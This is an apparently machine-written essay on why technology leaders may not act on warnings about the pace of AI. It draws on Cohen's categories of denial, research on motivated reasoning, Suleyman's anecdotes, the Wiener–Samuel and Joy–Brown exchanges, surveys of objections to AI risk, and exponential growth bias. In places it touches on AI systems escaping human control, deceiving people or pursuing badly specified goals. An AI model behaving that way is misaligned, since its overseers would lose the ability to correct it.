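# Why technology leaders may fail to respond to warnings about the pace of AI

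## What counts as a warning and as a failure to respond

A warning about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim, meant to prompt action, that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand, control or govern them. Many of these warnings go to technology leaders, meaning the founders, executives, investors and senior engineers who influence what companies build and when. Some come from colleagues. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, complained that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff at major AI firms signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development,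 according to Khaleej Times's *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026).

Leaders have often listened to such warnings and carried on. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes in *The Coming Wave* (written with Bhaskar) how he got blank stares when he told a boardroom of founders and chief executives about the threats he saw coming. The executives whom Khaleej Times interviewed in October 2026 expected the race to keep accelerating, whatever the petitioners or their own industry's best-known figures wanted. This is puzzling, because few people are better placed to judge the technology, but the leaders may simply have considered the warnings and found them weak.

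Non-response here means no change in plans, spending or rules after a warning. It covers leaders who thought the warning was wrong, those who preferred not to think about it, and those who agreed with it, even publicly, but changed nothing. The term is neutral, because a company can be right to ignore a bad argument. It is hard to say how often leaders fail to respond, partly because warnings that worked tend to be written about less.

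### The parts of a warning

Most warnings about pace combine two claims, that capabilities are increasing fast and that the resulting systems will be hard to control, with a call to act now. A July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, had all three. According to Business Standard's summary, Hassabis warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding, pointed to cyber, biological and nuclear risks, and proposed an industry body that would test the most capable models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

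These claims need different kinds of evidence. For growth, a common measure is the time horizon: the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model's success rate fell to 50%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, so it could be expected to finish about half of the tasks that take a specialist that long.

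The same paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker, applies the same method to a larger set of tasks. But the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges this as a limitation, because AI abilities differ a great deal between types of task. It tried the method on other domains, including self-driving and general computer use, often with weaker data. An executive can therefore accept the trend for programming and doubt it for hospital management, for example, without denying any of these findings. The length of a system's time horizon is also no evidence of whether people can control it. Evidence about control comes from other sources, such as how models behave in tests and what has gone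 wrong when companies used them.

The call to act is a further step, because it depends on whether acting would help. When others proposed slowing down in 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not think it made much sense. He argued that models then were too weak to operate coherently as autonomous agents or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. By September 2026 he favoured slowing down, arguing that current systems provided far more evidence about their capabilities and failures. In Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says he wants more people involved in directing and controlling AI but thinks anyone who expects to control its speed is deluded.

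A leader may agree that action is needed but oppose the particular action proposed. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation of AI models but opposes limits that the established laboratories negotiate among themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). His opposition to those limits should not be counted as a failure to respond to the warning.

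### Three kinds of denial

People who find a leader's reply unsatisfactory often say that the leader is "in denial", which can mean different things. The sociologist Stanley Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001), which is mainly about atrocities and the people who know of them and do nothing, sorts denials by what a person denies.

Literal denial means rejecting the facts by saying that something didn't happen or isn't true. Donald Trump used this form of denial when he called fears that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", as Asianet Newsable reported in September 2026.

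In interpretive denial, a person accepts that something happened but gives it a different meaning. Cohen's examples include governments that call torture "moderate physical pressure". A much milder example involves AI. When Khaleej Times asked Shady Khattab, a sales director at the software company Suse, about the calls for a slowdown, he didn't dispute that people had made them. He said they were about governance rather than a halt, and that control "doesn't mean by default to slow down". Yet one of the people making the calls, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had told an interviewer that it was a good time to slow down.

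In what Cohen called implicatory denial, a person accepts the facts and their usual meaning but rejects what they imply for his or her own conduct. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, responded this way when he said that the genie was "out of the bottle". He accepted that existing models can behave dangerously but argued that slowing the newest ones would not solve that problem.

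None of this shows that Trump, Khattab or Kurtz is in denial in the everyday sense. Cohen's categories describe the content of a statement and leave open whether it is true or sincere. He allows that a denial may be correct and made in good faith. It may also be a lie, or come from a half-aware state in which a person knows something and manages not to know it. Implicatory denials also "may be perfectly justified, both morally and factually". Cohen points out that it could be quite stupid to try to stop a mugging, and Kurtz may likewise be right about the genie.

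A second reason to borrow the scheme with care is that Cohen's central cases were massacres and torture, which had already happened and which investigators could document. A warning about pace is largely a forecast. Someone who doubts a forecast is not refusing to acknowledge a fact, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Literal denial fits best where a record exists, such as a measured time horizon or a security breach that a company has disclosed. It fits a predicted catastrophe only loosely, which is a weakness in the Trump example too.

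### From hearing to carrying out

Cohen also noted that denial can affect cognition (not acknowledging the facts), emotion (not feeling disturbed), morality (not recognising wrongness or responsibility) and action (not taking active steps). These categories are a good start for tracing how a warning leads to a decision, but they mostly describe one person's mind. In a company, the warning first has to reach someone with authority who understands it, and a worried employee usually has to speak up in a meeting before anyone decides. The process can be divided into seven steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

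| Step | How it can fail | Section that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The leader avoids the warning, or subordinates never pass it on | Avoiding unwelcome information; How groups and companies filter out bad news |
| Understanding | The leader follows the words but misjudges how quickly a doubling quantity grows | Misjudging how fast capabilities grow |
| Believing | The leader rejects the claim, for good reasons or bad ones | How audiences of technologists have answered warnings; When doubting a warning is reasonable, and what persuades |
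| Caring | The leader believes the claim and keeps it at a distance | Avoiding unwelcome information |
| Speaking up | Worried people stay quiet in front of their peers or superiors | How groups and companies filter out bad news |
| Deciding | The leader expects to lose to rivals by acting alone | Why leaders who accept a warning may still not act |
| Carrying out | The leader decides, and the organisation goes on as before | Why leaders who accept a warning may still not act |

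The order is a convenience, since people can decide first and form their beliefs afterwards, and an engineer may speak up while still unsure what to believe. Separating the failures is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A clearer chart might help an executive who has misjudged a growth rate, but it will not help one who understands the chart and expects a competitor to press on regardless. The section "Governance that does not depend on leaders being convinced" covers rules for that situation.

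### Telling denial from disagreement

Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, falls between an honest mistake and a lie. The standard account, the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal searches memory for beliefs and rules of inference that support the preferred conclusion and assembles them into a case that would satisfy a neutral observer. The person doesn't notice that the search is biased and that it would have turned up different material if they had wanted a different conclusion.

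Kunda argues that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they cannot build a respectable case for the one they prefer. This matters for warnings about AI because such a case is easier to build when the evidence is ambiguous, and forecasts about AI are open to interpretation. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews research suggesting that motivated reasoning is especially common with information of this kind. Whether expertise protects against it is unsettled. Some of the studies cited in the paper link better scientific reasoning to less bias, but in others, people used the same skills to rationalise what they already thought.

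This is hard to prove in a given case. When CNBC asked Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, whether the slowdown debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, he answered, "No, not in the least." Broadcom sells such chips, so he has an obvious reason to want this to be true. He presumably also knows a lot about his customers' orders, so he may have an excellent reason to believe it. He would give the same answer either way. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem: what people want and what they already believe tend to favor the same conclusion, so an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which produced it. Silence is even harder to interpret because, as Cohen observes, it can look like indifference in someone who cares intensely.

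He also points out that anyone who calls a person "in denial" about something she claims not to know must assume that she does know it. Someone who says this of a technology leader who dismisses a warning about AI therefore assumes that the warning is correct and that the leader can see that it is, which is usually what the two sides are arguing about.

A diagnosis of denial therefore needs evidence beyond the disagreement, such as signs that doubt rises with personal stakes. Kunda found this pattern in a set of studies in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This gap alone is weak evidence of denial, since the heavy consumers may already have thought caffeine safe. But men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine and had nothing at stake, showed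 no such gap, and women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious.

A later study by Sherman and Kunda also tested the opposite conclusion. Some participants read about a study that found caffeine worsened a disease, and others read that it slowed the disease. Heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded by the first version, and light consumers by the second. The readers threatened by the version they got listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones. They were biased in holding bad news to a stricter standard, even though they read it carefully.

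The equivalent for a technology leader would be applying different standards to the same kind of evidence. Suppose an executive cites a rising benchmark to investors as proof of progress, then dismisses the same benchmark as meaningless when a critic uses it to argue for caution. That is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than any amount of blunt disagreement. Other signs would be a new objection each time someone answers the last one, or internal documents that contradict the public position, though such documents may point to lying instead.

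Even a double standard can be reasonable, because well-founded prior beliefs justify extra scrutiny of surprising claims. A physicist should examine a perpetual motion machine more severely than a toaster. Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the influence of beliefs from that of wishes in a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study. Some knew the study's results when they rated it and some did not. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues add that the separation is still open to dispute, since people may believe something because they want it to be true.

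A company could borrow the idea by asking its executives, before anyone runs a safety test, to judge the test and write down which result would worry them. Most public arguments about the pace of AI don't allow such a clean check, because an executive's career has no control group and a remark to a reporter shows what someone concluded but very little about how they reached that conclusion.

The same tests apply to the people giving the warnings. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, suggested that the campaign for a slower pace could be a commercial strategy as well as a safety effort, and called it "a ninja move". His suspicion has the same weakness as a charge of denial against Tan, because a motive does not prove bias. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and that we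 may notice it only in people who disagree with us. A researcher who accepts a weak benchmark because the trend it shows is frightening is also applying a double standard.

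## How audiences of technologists have answered warnings

Most accounts of how technologists receive a warning come from whoever gave it. Mustafa Suleyman's is one of the more detailed, and it has the advantage of covering both sides. In "The Trap", part of the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar describe two meetings several years apart, one where Suleyman gave the warning and one where he sat in the audience.

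### The boardroom and the seminar

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and a few years later made a slide deck about AI's long-term economic and social effects. He showed it to about a dozen founders, chief executives and technologists in a boardroom on the West Coast of the United States. He told them AI could bring massive invasions of privacy, a flood of misinformation and new kinds of cyberweapon.

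AI could also put large numbers of people out of work. Mechanisation first makes particular tasks more efficient, he argued, then makes whole roles redundant, and soon entire sectors need far fewer workers. Over the next few decades, AI would do this to what he called "intellectual manual labor". Earlier machines created new jobs while destroying old ones, but AI might be able to do most of the new jobs too. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* in which the people of Springfield charge forward with clubs and torches. "The pitchforks are coming," he said, meaning for the people in the room.

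After staring blankly, the listeners asked Suleyman why economic indicators showed no sign of what he was describing. They said that AI would stimulate new demand, which would create jobs, and that it would make people more productive. They conceded that there might be some risks, but not very bad ones, and said that people were smart and had always found solutions. As Suleyman remembers it, they were then ready for the next presentation.

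The other meeting was a seminar on technology risks at a well-known university, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how quickly the price was falling for DNA synthesisers, machines that make strands of DNA to order. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage, and anyone with graduate training in biology, or enough enthusiasm to learn online, could use one. The professor feared that someone could soon create a pathogen deadlier and more transmissible than anything in nature. It might spread without symptoms or resist treatment, and its maker could order any missing DNA by mail. The professor concluded that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people.

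People in the audience squirmed and coughed, then started to hedge. They said there must be effective controls, or the diseases must be difficult to create, or somebody could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman was "frankly shaken" and said nothing. That evening everyone, including Suleyman, went out to dinner and chatted as usual.

Stanley Cohen's three kinds of denial sort these replies reasonably well, although several could go in more than one place.

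| Meeting | Reply | Kind of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Boardroom | Economic indicators show no sign of this | Literal: it questions whether the job losses are coming |
| Boardroom | AI will create new demand and new jobs | Literal: it accepts automation but rejects the predicted unemployment |
| Boardroom | AI will augment people and make them more productive | Interpretive: replacement becomes assistance |
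| Boardroom | There are some risks, but they aren't too bad | Interpretive: it makes the problem smaller |
| Boardroom | People are smart and have always found solutions | Implicatory: nobody in the room needs to do anything |
| Seminar | It can't be true; such diseases must be hard to make | Literal |
| Seminar | There must be effective controls | Literal if it means that nobody could do this, implicatory if it means that someone else is handling it |
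| Seminar | Somebody could lock down the databases and secure the hardware | Implicatory if the speaker leaves the work to others, otherwise a proposal |
| Seminar | Dinner as usual, because "something would turn up" | Implicatory, in conduct |

The suggestion to lock down databases is hard to classify. The professor presumably wanted measures of that sort, so the remark counts as denial only if nobody followed it up. The scheme also has no place for the blank stares or for Suleyman's silence. By his own account he was the most disturbed person in the seminar, but to anyone watching he would have seemed to have nothing to say.

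### Pessimism aversion

The professor's talk bothered Suleyman for months, and he wondered why neither he nor anyone else was taking it more seriously. His explanation is pessimism aversion, which he and Bhaskar define in their glossary as the tendency of people, "particularly elites", to ignore, downplay or reject narratives they see as overly negative. They class it as a variant of optimism bias. The "pessimism-aversion trap" is the misguided analysis people produce when they are overwhelmed by a fear of confronting dark possibilities, and the resulting tendency to look the other way.

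The glossary describes behaviour, which an observer could record, while the definition of the trap adds a cause (fear) and a verdict (the analysis is misguided). To show that the boardroom had fallen into the trap, Suleyman would have to show that the executives were afraid and that they were wrong, and a question about economic indicators is evidence of neither. The seminar fits the definition better, since people who shuffle and squirm are plausibly uncomfortable, though a biologist could have squirmed because the professor was exaggerating. The section "Avoiding unwelcome information" covers psychologists' more direct tests of whether people avoid unpleasant information.

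Suleyman thinks that almost everyone has some version of the reaction, but that it tends to come from people in secure and powerful positions, who can cope with superficial change and struggle with a real challenge to their world order. Many of them readily agree with critics of technology, he writes, and "nod along without actually taking any action". This is Cohen's implicatory denial, observed in people whom Suleyman knows. He expects readers to object that change is usually incremental, that institutions cope with crises better than he supposes, and that history is full of doomsayers who were wrong. He then calls pessimism aversion "an emotional response". That might explain why someone likes these objections, but it doesn't answer them. (He spends much of the rest of the book arguing the case on its merits.)

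He also applies the idea to himself, saying that he has felt the reaction throughout his career and was stuck in it "for too long". Because he includes himself, the concept is hard to dismiss as an insult for opponents, and an unflattering admission is more believable than a flattering one. It is still evidence about only one person's motives, and people aren't always good judges of their own.

The two scenes are weak evidence of how technology leaders behave. Suleyman published them in 2023, probably about ten years after the boardroom meeting. He supplies no transcript and names nobody in either audience. He paraphrases the objections in quick succession, so a reader can't tell whether they came from a dozen people or just one. A speaker whose talk went badly may also remember the weaker objections better than the good ones.

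The biggest gap in Suleyman's account is that he doesn't report what any listener did afterwards, so the scenes can't establish that anyone failed to respond. An executive who stared blankly at the pitchforks could later have commissioned a study of automation. Suleyman also doesn't report asking the boardroom for anything more specific than making the future better, so it's hard to say what would have counted as a response. Neither talk was quite a warning about pace in the sense used here, since the boardroom heard mainly about jobs and misuse and the seminar heard about biology. The scenes are decent evidence that technologists sometimes give replies like these, but they don't show how often or why.

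### Wiener and Samuel

Written exchanges avoid some of these problems because each side chose its own words. One of the earliest began with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which argued that machines could act too fast for the people meant to supervise them. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article appeared in *Science* in May 1960 and came from a lecture he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science the previous December.

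Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they wouldn't understand it soon enough. A driver who sees a wall can in principle stop the car, but may hit the wall before reacting. In the same way, people's criticism of what a fast machine had done could be correct but come long after it would have been useful.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program gives numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, adds them up for each possible move and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics he might not have foreseen. The programmer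 had chosen the factors but no longer had complete control over how the program used them.

This would matter little if the machine's goal matched its owner's, but Wiener thought that people were bad at saying what they wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned from war games might sacrifice the country to win a real war on points. An off switch is not enough in such cases, because the owner also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because no information comes back about where the limbs are.

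He ended by discussing science as a whole, which develops over so long a time that a single researcher sees only a little of it. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better. This is recognisably a warning about pace, although he asked his readers only to imagine where the new techniques might lead.

The reply came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program that learned from experience and so had good reason to think the warning applied to him. *Science* published his refutation in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone hasn't put in. To think otherwise, he wrote, was either to believe in magic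 or to believe that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Samuel's best argument is that a machine has no will of its own. If a program seems to intend something, then a programmer either specified that intention or supplied the rules by which the program derived it from one the programmer had specified. This is a good answer to the part of Wiener's writing that suggested machines would have ambitions. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener's lecture opened with the predictions of the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who thought that machines would out-evolve humanity and rule over it. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up running their masters.

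The argument doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, because the factory has no will and still ruins him by doing exactly what he put into it. Wiener had also answered Samuel's slogan in advance. He complained on his first page that people say nothing can come out of a machine that hasn't gone in, and then conclude that they can step in whenever they like. This doesn't follow, because someone can write every rule in a program and still fail to see what the rules will produce, or see it too late. Readers who think that the brain is a physical system could readily accept the second option in Samuel's choice between magic and mechanism.

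Headlines favored Samuel's side. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962), who was still at IBM, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". IBM's interest in selling computers may not fully explain his view, since he still held it in 1981, when he was writing on Stanford letterhead. In draft comments on Wiener's career, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified.

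In the drafts, Samuel was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener was relaxed about automation because he thought computers would always be much simpler than brains. Samuel admitted that by 1981 that gap had narrowed a great deal, and that computers were doing the kinds of information work Wiener had thought they couldn't do. Automatic factories had turned out to be harder than Wiener expected, largely because even menial factory jobs need vision. Samuel even granted that the new chips would have made Wiener more worried. Yet he judged the 1952 conclusion, that the only danger lay in human stupidity, to be "still valid", for a different reason from Wiener's. He thought that machines had no will, and that more powerful chips didn't change that.

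Wiener and Samuel also agreed more about the source of the danger than their quarrel suggests, since both blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for the failings of people. The two men disagreed about whether people would notice their mistakes in time, and Samuel's remarks about genies and magic are irrelevant to that question.

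His slogan was also already common. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) recalled hearing at computing symposia that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché had been a useful way to explain early computers to beginners, but had begun to sound less convincing once computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems.

### Joy, Brown and Duguid

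Forty years after Wiener's article, a warning came from inside the industry. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he talked in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic predictions about intelligent machines. Joy thought much of the danger came from the new technologies' potential to copy themselves, because a self-replicating device or organism, unlike a bomb, could go on spreading after a single mistake.

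Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums. Joy had also co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology. Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000), in a local newspaper, described the essay as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy also proposed an action, which Wiener's article and Suleyman's boardroom talk did not. He wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

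John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote the best-known reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They agreed that the new technologies posed a profound challenge, particularly if they could replicate themselves, and that it was vital to recognise the problems. But they objected to the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy. They argued that a prophet who looks only at the technology sees nothing in its way, so the threat seems disproportionately large and every possible solution seems tiny.

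Technologists' strongest argument against such warnings is that society changes technologies as they develop. Governments regulate them, courts assign liability, customers refuse to buy and neighbours protest. A forecast that extends a technical trend and ignores these responses will probably be wrong, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. Brown and Duguid, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, illustrate this with nuclear power. In the 1950s, when industrial reactors were barely past the design stage, futurists predicted a miniature reactor in every home. Enthusiasts went on to forecast the death of the city and the decline of the corporation, while pessimists expected an apocalypse.

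The example is good evidence against the enthusiasts but weaker against the pessimists, because the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was small, and because people who had taken the pessimists seriously did some of the tempering that Brown and Duguid rely on. If everyone who hears a warning trusts society to deal with it, nobody will act on it. The argument also assumes that institutions have time to react. That was a fair assumption about reactors, which take years to build, but Joy worried that self-replication might not leave that time, and Wiener had made a similar point about fast machines.

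In Cohen's terms the reply is mostly interpretive, since Brown and Duguid accept the problem and dispute its proportions. But calling it denial would go too far, because they argue against a forecast and for other solutions. Joy's proposal to restrict knowledge was also drastic enough that a reasonable person might look for alternatives.

Other readers rejected Joy's remedy, relinquishment, for contradictory reasons. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, didn't believe in the danger. He wrote that chips were getting faster, but that this didn't mean they would get smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) called this shortsighted because machines were already getting smarter. He shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies, he said, but he also opposed relinquishment.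 Although both men opposed Joy's proposal, better evidence about machine intelligence could have changed only Dertouzos's mind.

### Catalogues of dismissal

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that when he introduces a technical audience to the risk from AI, he can see thought bubbles forming that begin "But, but, but..." He sorts these responses into denial, deflection and instant solutions. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the passage at length.

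The deniers Russell describes say that the problem can't be real. He thinks some of their reasons are wishful thinking and others have more substance. Deflectors accept that the problem is real but argue that nobody should try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it at all. Others offer instant solutions, such as putting the AI in a box, merging with it, working alongside it in human-AI teams, letting it choose its own objectives, or leaving out human goals such as self-preservation. Russell finds some of these suggestions instantly regrettable but thinks others come close to the real nature of the problem, perhaps by accident.

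What Russell calls denial roughly matches Cohen's literal denial, and what he calls deflection roughly matches Cohen's implicatory denial. The instant solution has no equivalent in Cohen's scheme, probably because people confronted with a massacre don't propose quick technical fixes, but it is a natural response for engineers. The people in Suleyman's seminar who wanted to lock down the databases were offering one, and they may have thought they were helping.

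Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled a longer list of objections, drawing on earlier lists that include Russell's and Alan Turing's. He groups them under priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list includes all three of Russell's deflections: that AI can't be made safe, that something else is more important and that it is better to keep quiet. It also includes the instant solutions, such as turning the machine off or reprogramming it. Some of the ethical objections he lists fit neither Russell's scheme nor Cohen's. For example, someone who says "let the smarter beings win" accepts the forecast and what it means for humanity, and doesn't mind.

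Yampolskiy also classifies the objectors. Some are not experts, and others are experts in building AI. He thinks that expertise no more qualifies them to judge AI's safety than knowing about cement qualifies someone to place emergency exits. Some have read only weak versions of the arguments. Others have a conflict of interest, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies that reassured the public. He reports that a paper on deliberately malicious AI prompted some senior researchers to raise concerns about its effect on the field's development and funding. That is slight evidence for his claim about conflicts of interest. Most of the rest is analogy, and the cement argument would also disqualify many of the people who give warnings.

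*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the later and larger survey, sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so readers are told an objection is wrong before they read it. Objections about timing, for example, appear under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise at the start to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but later say they cannot comment on ulterior motives. The survey is still useful because it preserves several objections that are better than the headings suggest.

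The computer scientist Michael Littman compared early work on the safety of general AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The AI researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and people to learn from the small failures. His argument is stronger than the boardroom's claim that people have always found solutions, because he explains how they would find them. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that doomsday scenarios require a long sequence of things to go wrong, and that a break anywhere in the sequence prevents the disaster.

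Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer Shah by saying that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that his estimate is wrong. They answer Shermer by saying that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't address a claim about the end of the world. They give Littman a stronger answer, that AI systems already exist and so there is something to study. This answer has grown stronger since he made the remark in 2015, because companies can now run safety experiments on highly capable models.

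People on one side of the argument compiled both surveys. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but his evidence for a consensus is largely open letters, industry coalitions and the views of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are worried. One of his own examples is a panel of experts on the long-term future of AI, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened in 2009. The panel reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It is better evidence of any consensus among AI experts that year than a list of worried people would be.

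Yampolskiy accepts that "scepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because they don't exist and nobody can test them. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of systems already in use. The surveys list objections that somebody has made without counting how many people hold them, and the objectors include psychologists and web developers as well as people who run technology companies.

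### Replies that recur

Even so, the similarities between the replies are striking.

| Reply | To Wiener | To Joy | In Suleyman's account | In the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability is not coming | A machine can do nothing until someone tells it how | Faster chips won't be smarter chips | Economic indicators show no sign; such diseases must be hard to make | Superintelligence is impossible or very far off |
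| People will stay in control | The programmer supplies the intentions | Society tempers technology | People have always found solutions | We can always turn it off; regulation will prevent problems |
| The warning neglects the benefits | Computers have greatly helped human progress | – | AI will create jobs and empower people | The benefits far outweigh the risks |
| The person warning is irrational | "Paranoid"; believes in magic | "Doom-and-gloom" | Catastrophising | "Paranoid", "magical thinking", "doom-and-gloom" |

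Samuel's slogan has lasted particularly well. Yampolskiy lists a very similar objection, that machines don't develop drives for self-preservation and control unless someone programs them in. Another objection on his list, that AI can't come up with novel plans, is close to the belief Wiener was attacking in 1960. The insults have hardly changed either, and three that Yampolskiy collected match terms Samuel, Brown and Duguid had used years before.

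Audiences have also persistently associated these warnings with fiction. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, introduced the subject with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of "bombastic" science-fiction magazines. Wiener had used the apprentice too, but his point was about information. The boy would have drowned if he had needed to look up the spell that stopped the broom. The 2009 panel opposed "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", although AI researchers had by then been giving such warnings for half a century.

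The warnings that technologists have answered since 1960 were about different dangers. Wiener feared fast machines with badly specified purposes, Joy feared things that copy themselves, and Suleyman told the boardroom about unemployment and misuse. The similarity of the replies doesn't show that they are wrong, because a correct reply would also recur for as long as people kept raising the objection. Anyone who predicted, when Joy wrote, that humans would probably still be here in 2026 was right. The section "When doubting a warning is reasonable, and what persuades" covers how far the economic objections raised in the boardroom held up.

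A useful test of a reply to a warning is whether it changes as machines become more capable. People said of a checkers program that "It does only what we put in", and they have said much the same of every system since, so this reply probably doesn't depend much on what a system can do. Littman's remark about airbags does depend on what systems can do, as did Dario Amodei's opposition in 2023 to a slowdown, which he dropped once models had become more capable.

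## Misjudging how fast capabilities grow

Technology leaders can take a warning about the pace of AI seriously and still misjudge it. Most people underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, an error called exponential growth bias that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. If technology leaders make the same error, some may be preparing for AI that improves much more slowly than the AI they are building, even if neither fear nor self-interest affects their judgment.

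Exponential growth is easy to underestimate, partly because it looks insignificant for so long. Duke University's *The AI Bottle* (2026) repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's illustration of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is still 97% empty, and an observer would see no reason to look for a second one.

### Measuring the error

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the error with a formula. Suppose something starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate i for T periods. Its true value at the end is (1 + i)^T. Levy and Tasoff assume that a person instead perceives

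(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

where α, the person's accuracy, runs from 0 to 1. It is as if only part of the growth went on to produce more growth and the rest sat idle. When α is 1, the second term disappears and the person is right. When α is 0, the person sees a straight line, 1 + iT.

A quantity that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in two years. A person with an α of 0 expects it to grow 9-fold, and a person with an α of 0.6 expects about 46-fold. Both correctly expect it to double in the first three months, so a test covering only that period would not show who will be wrong later.

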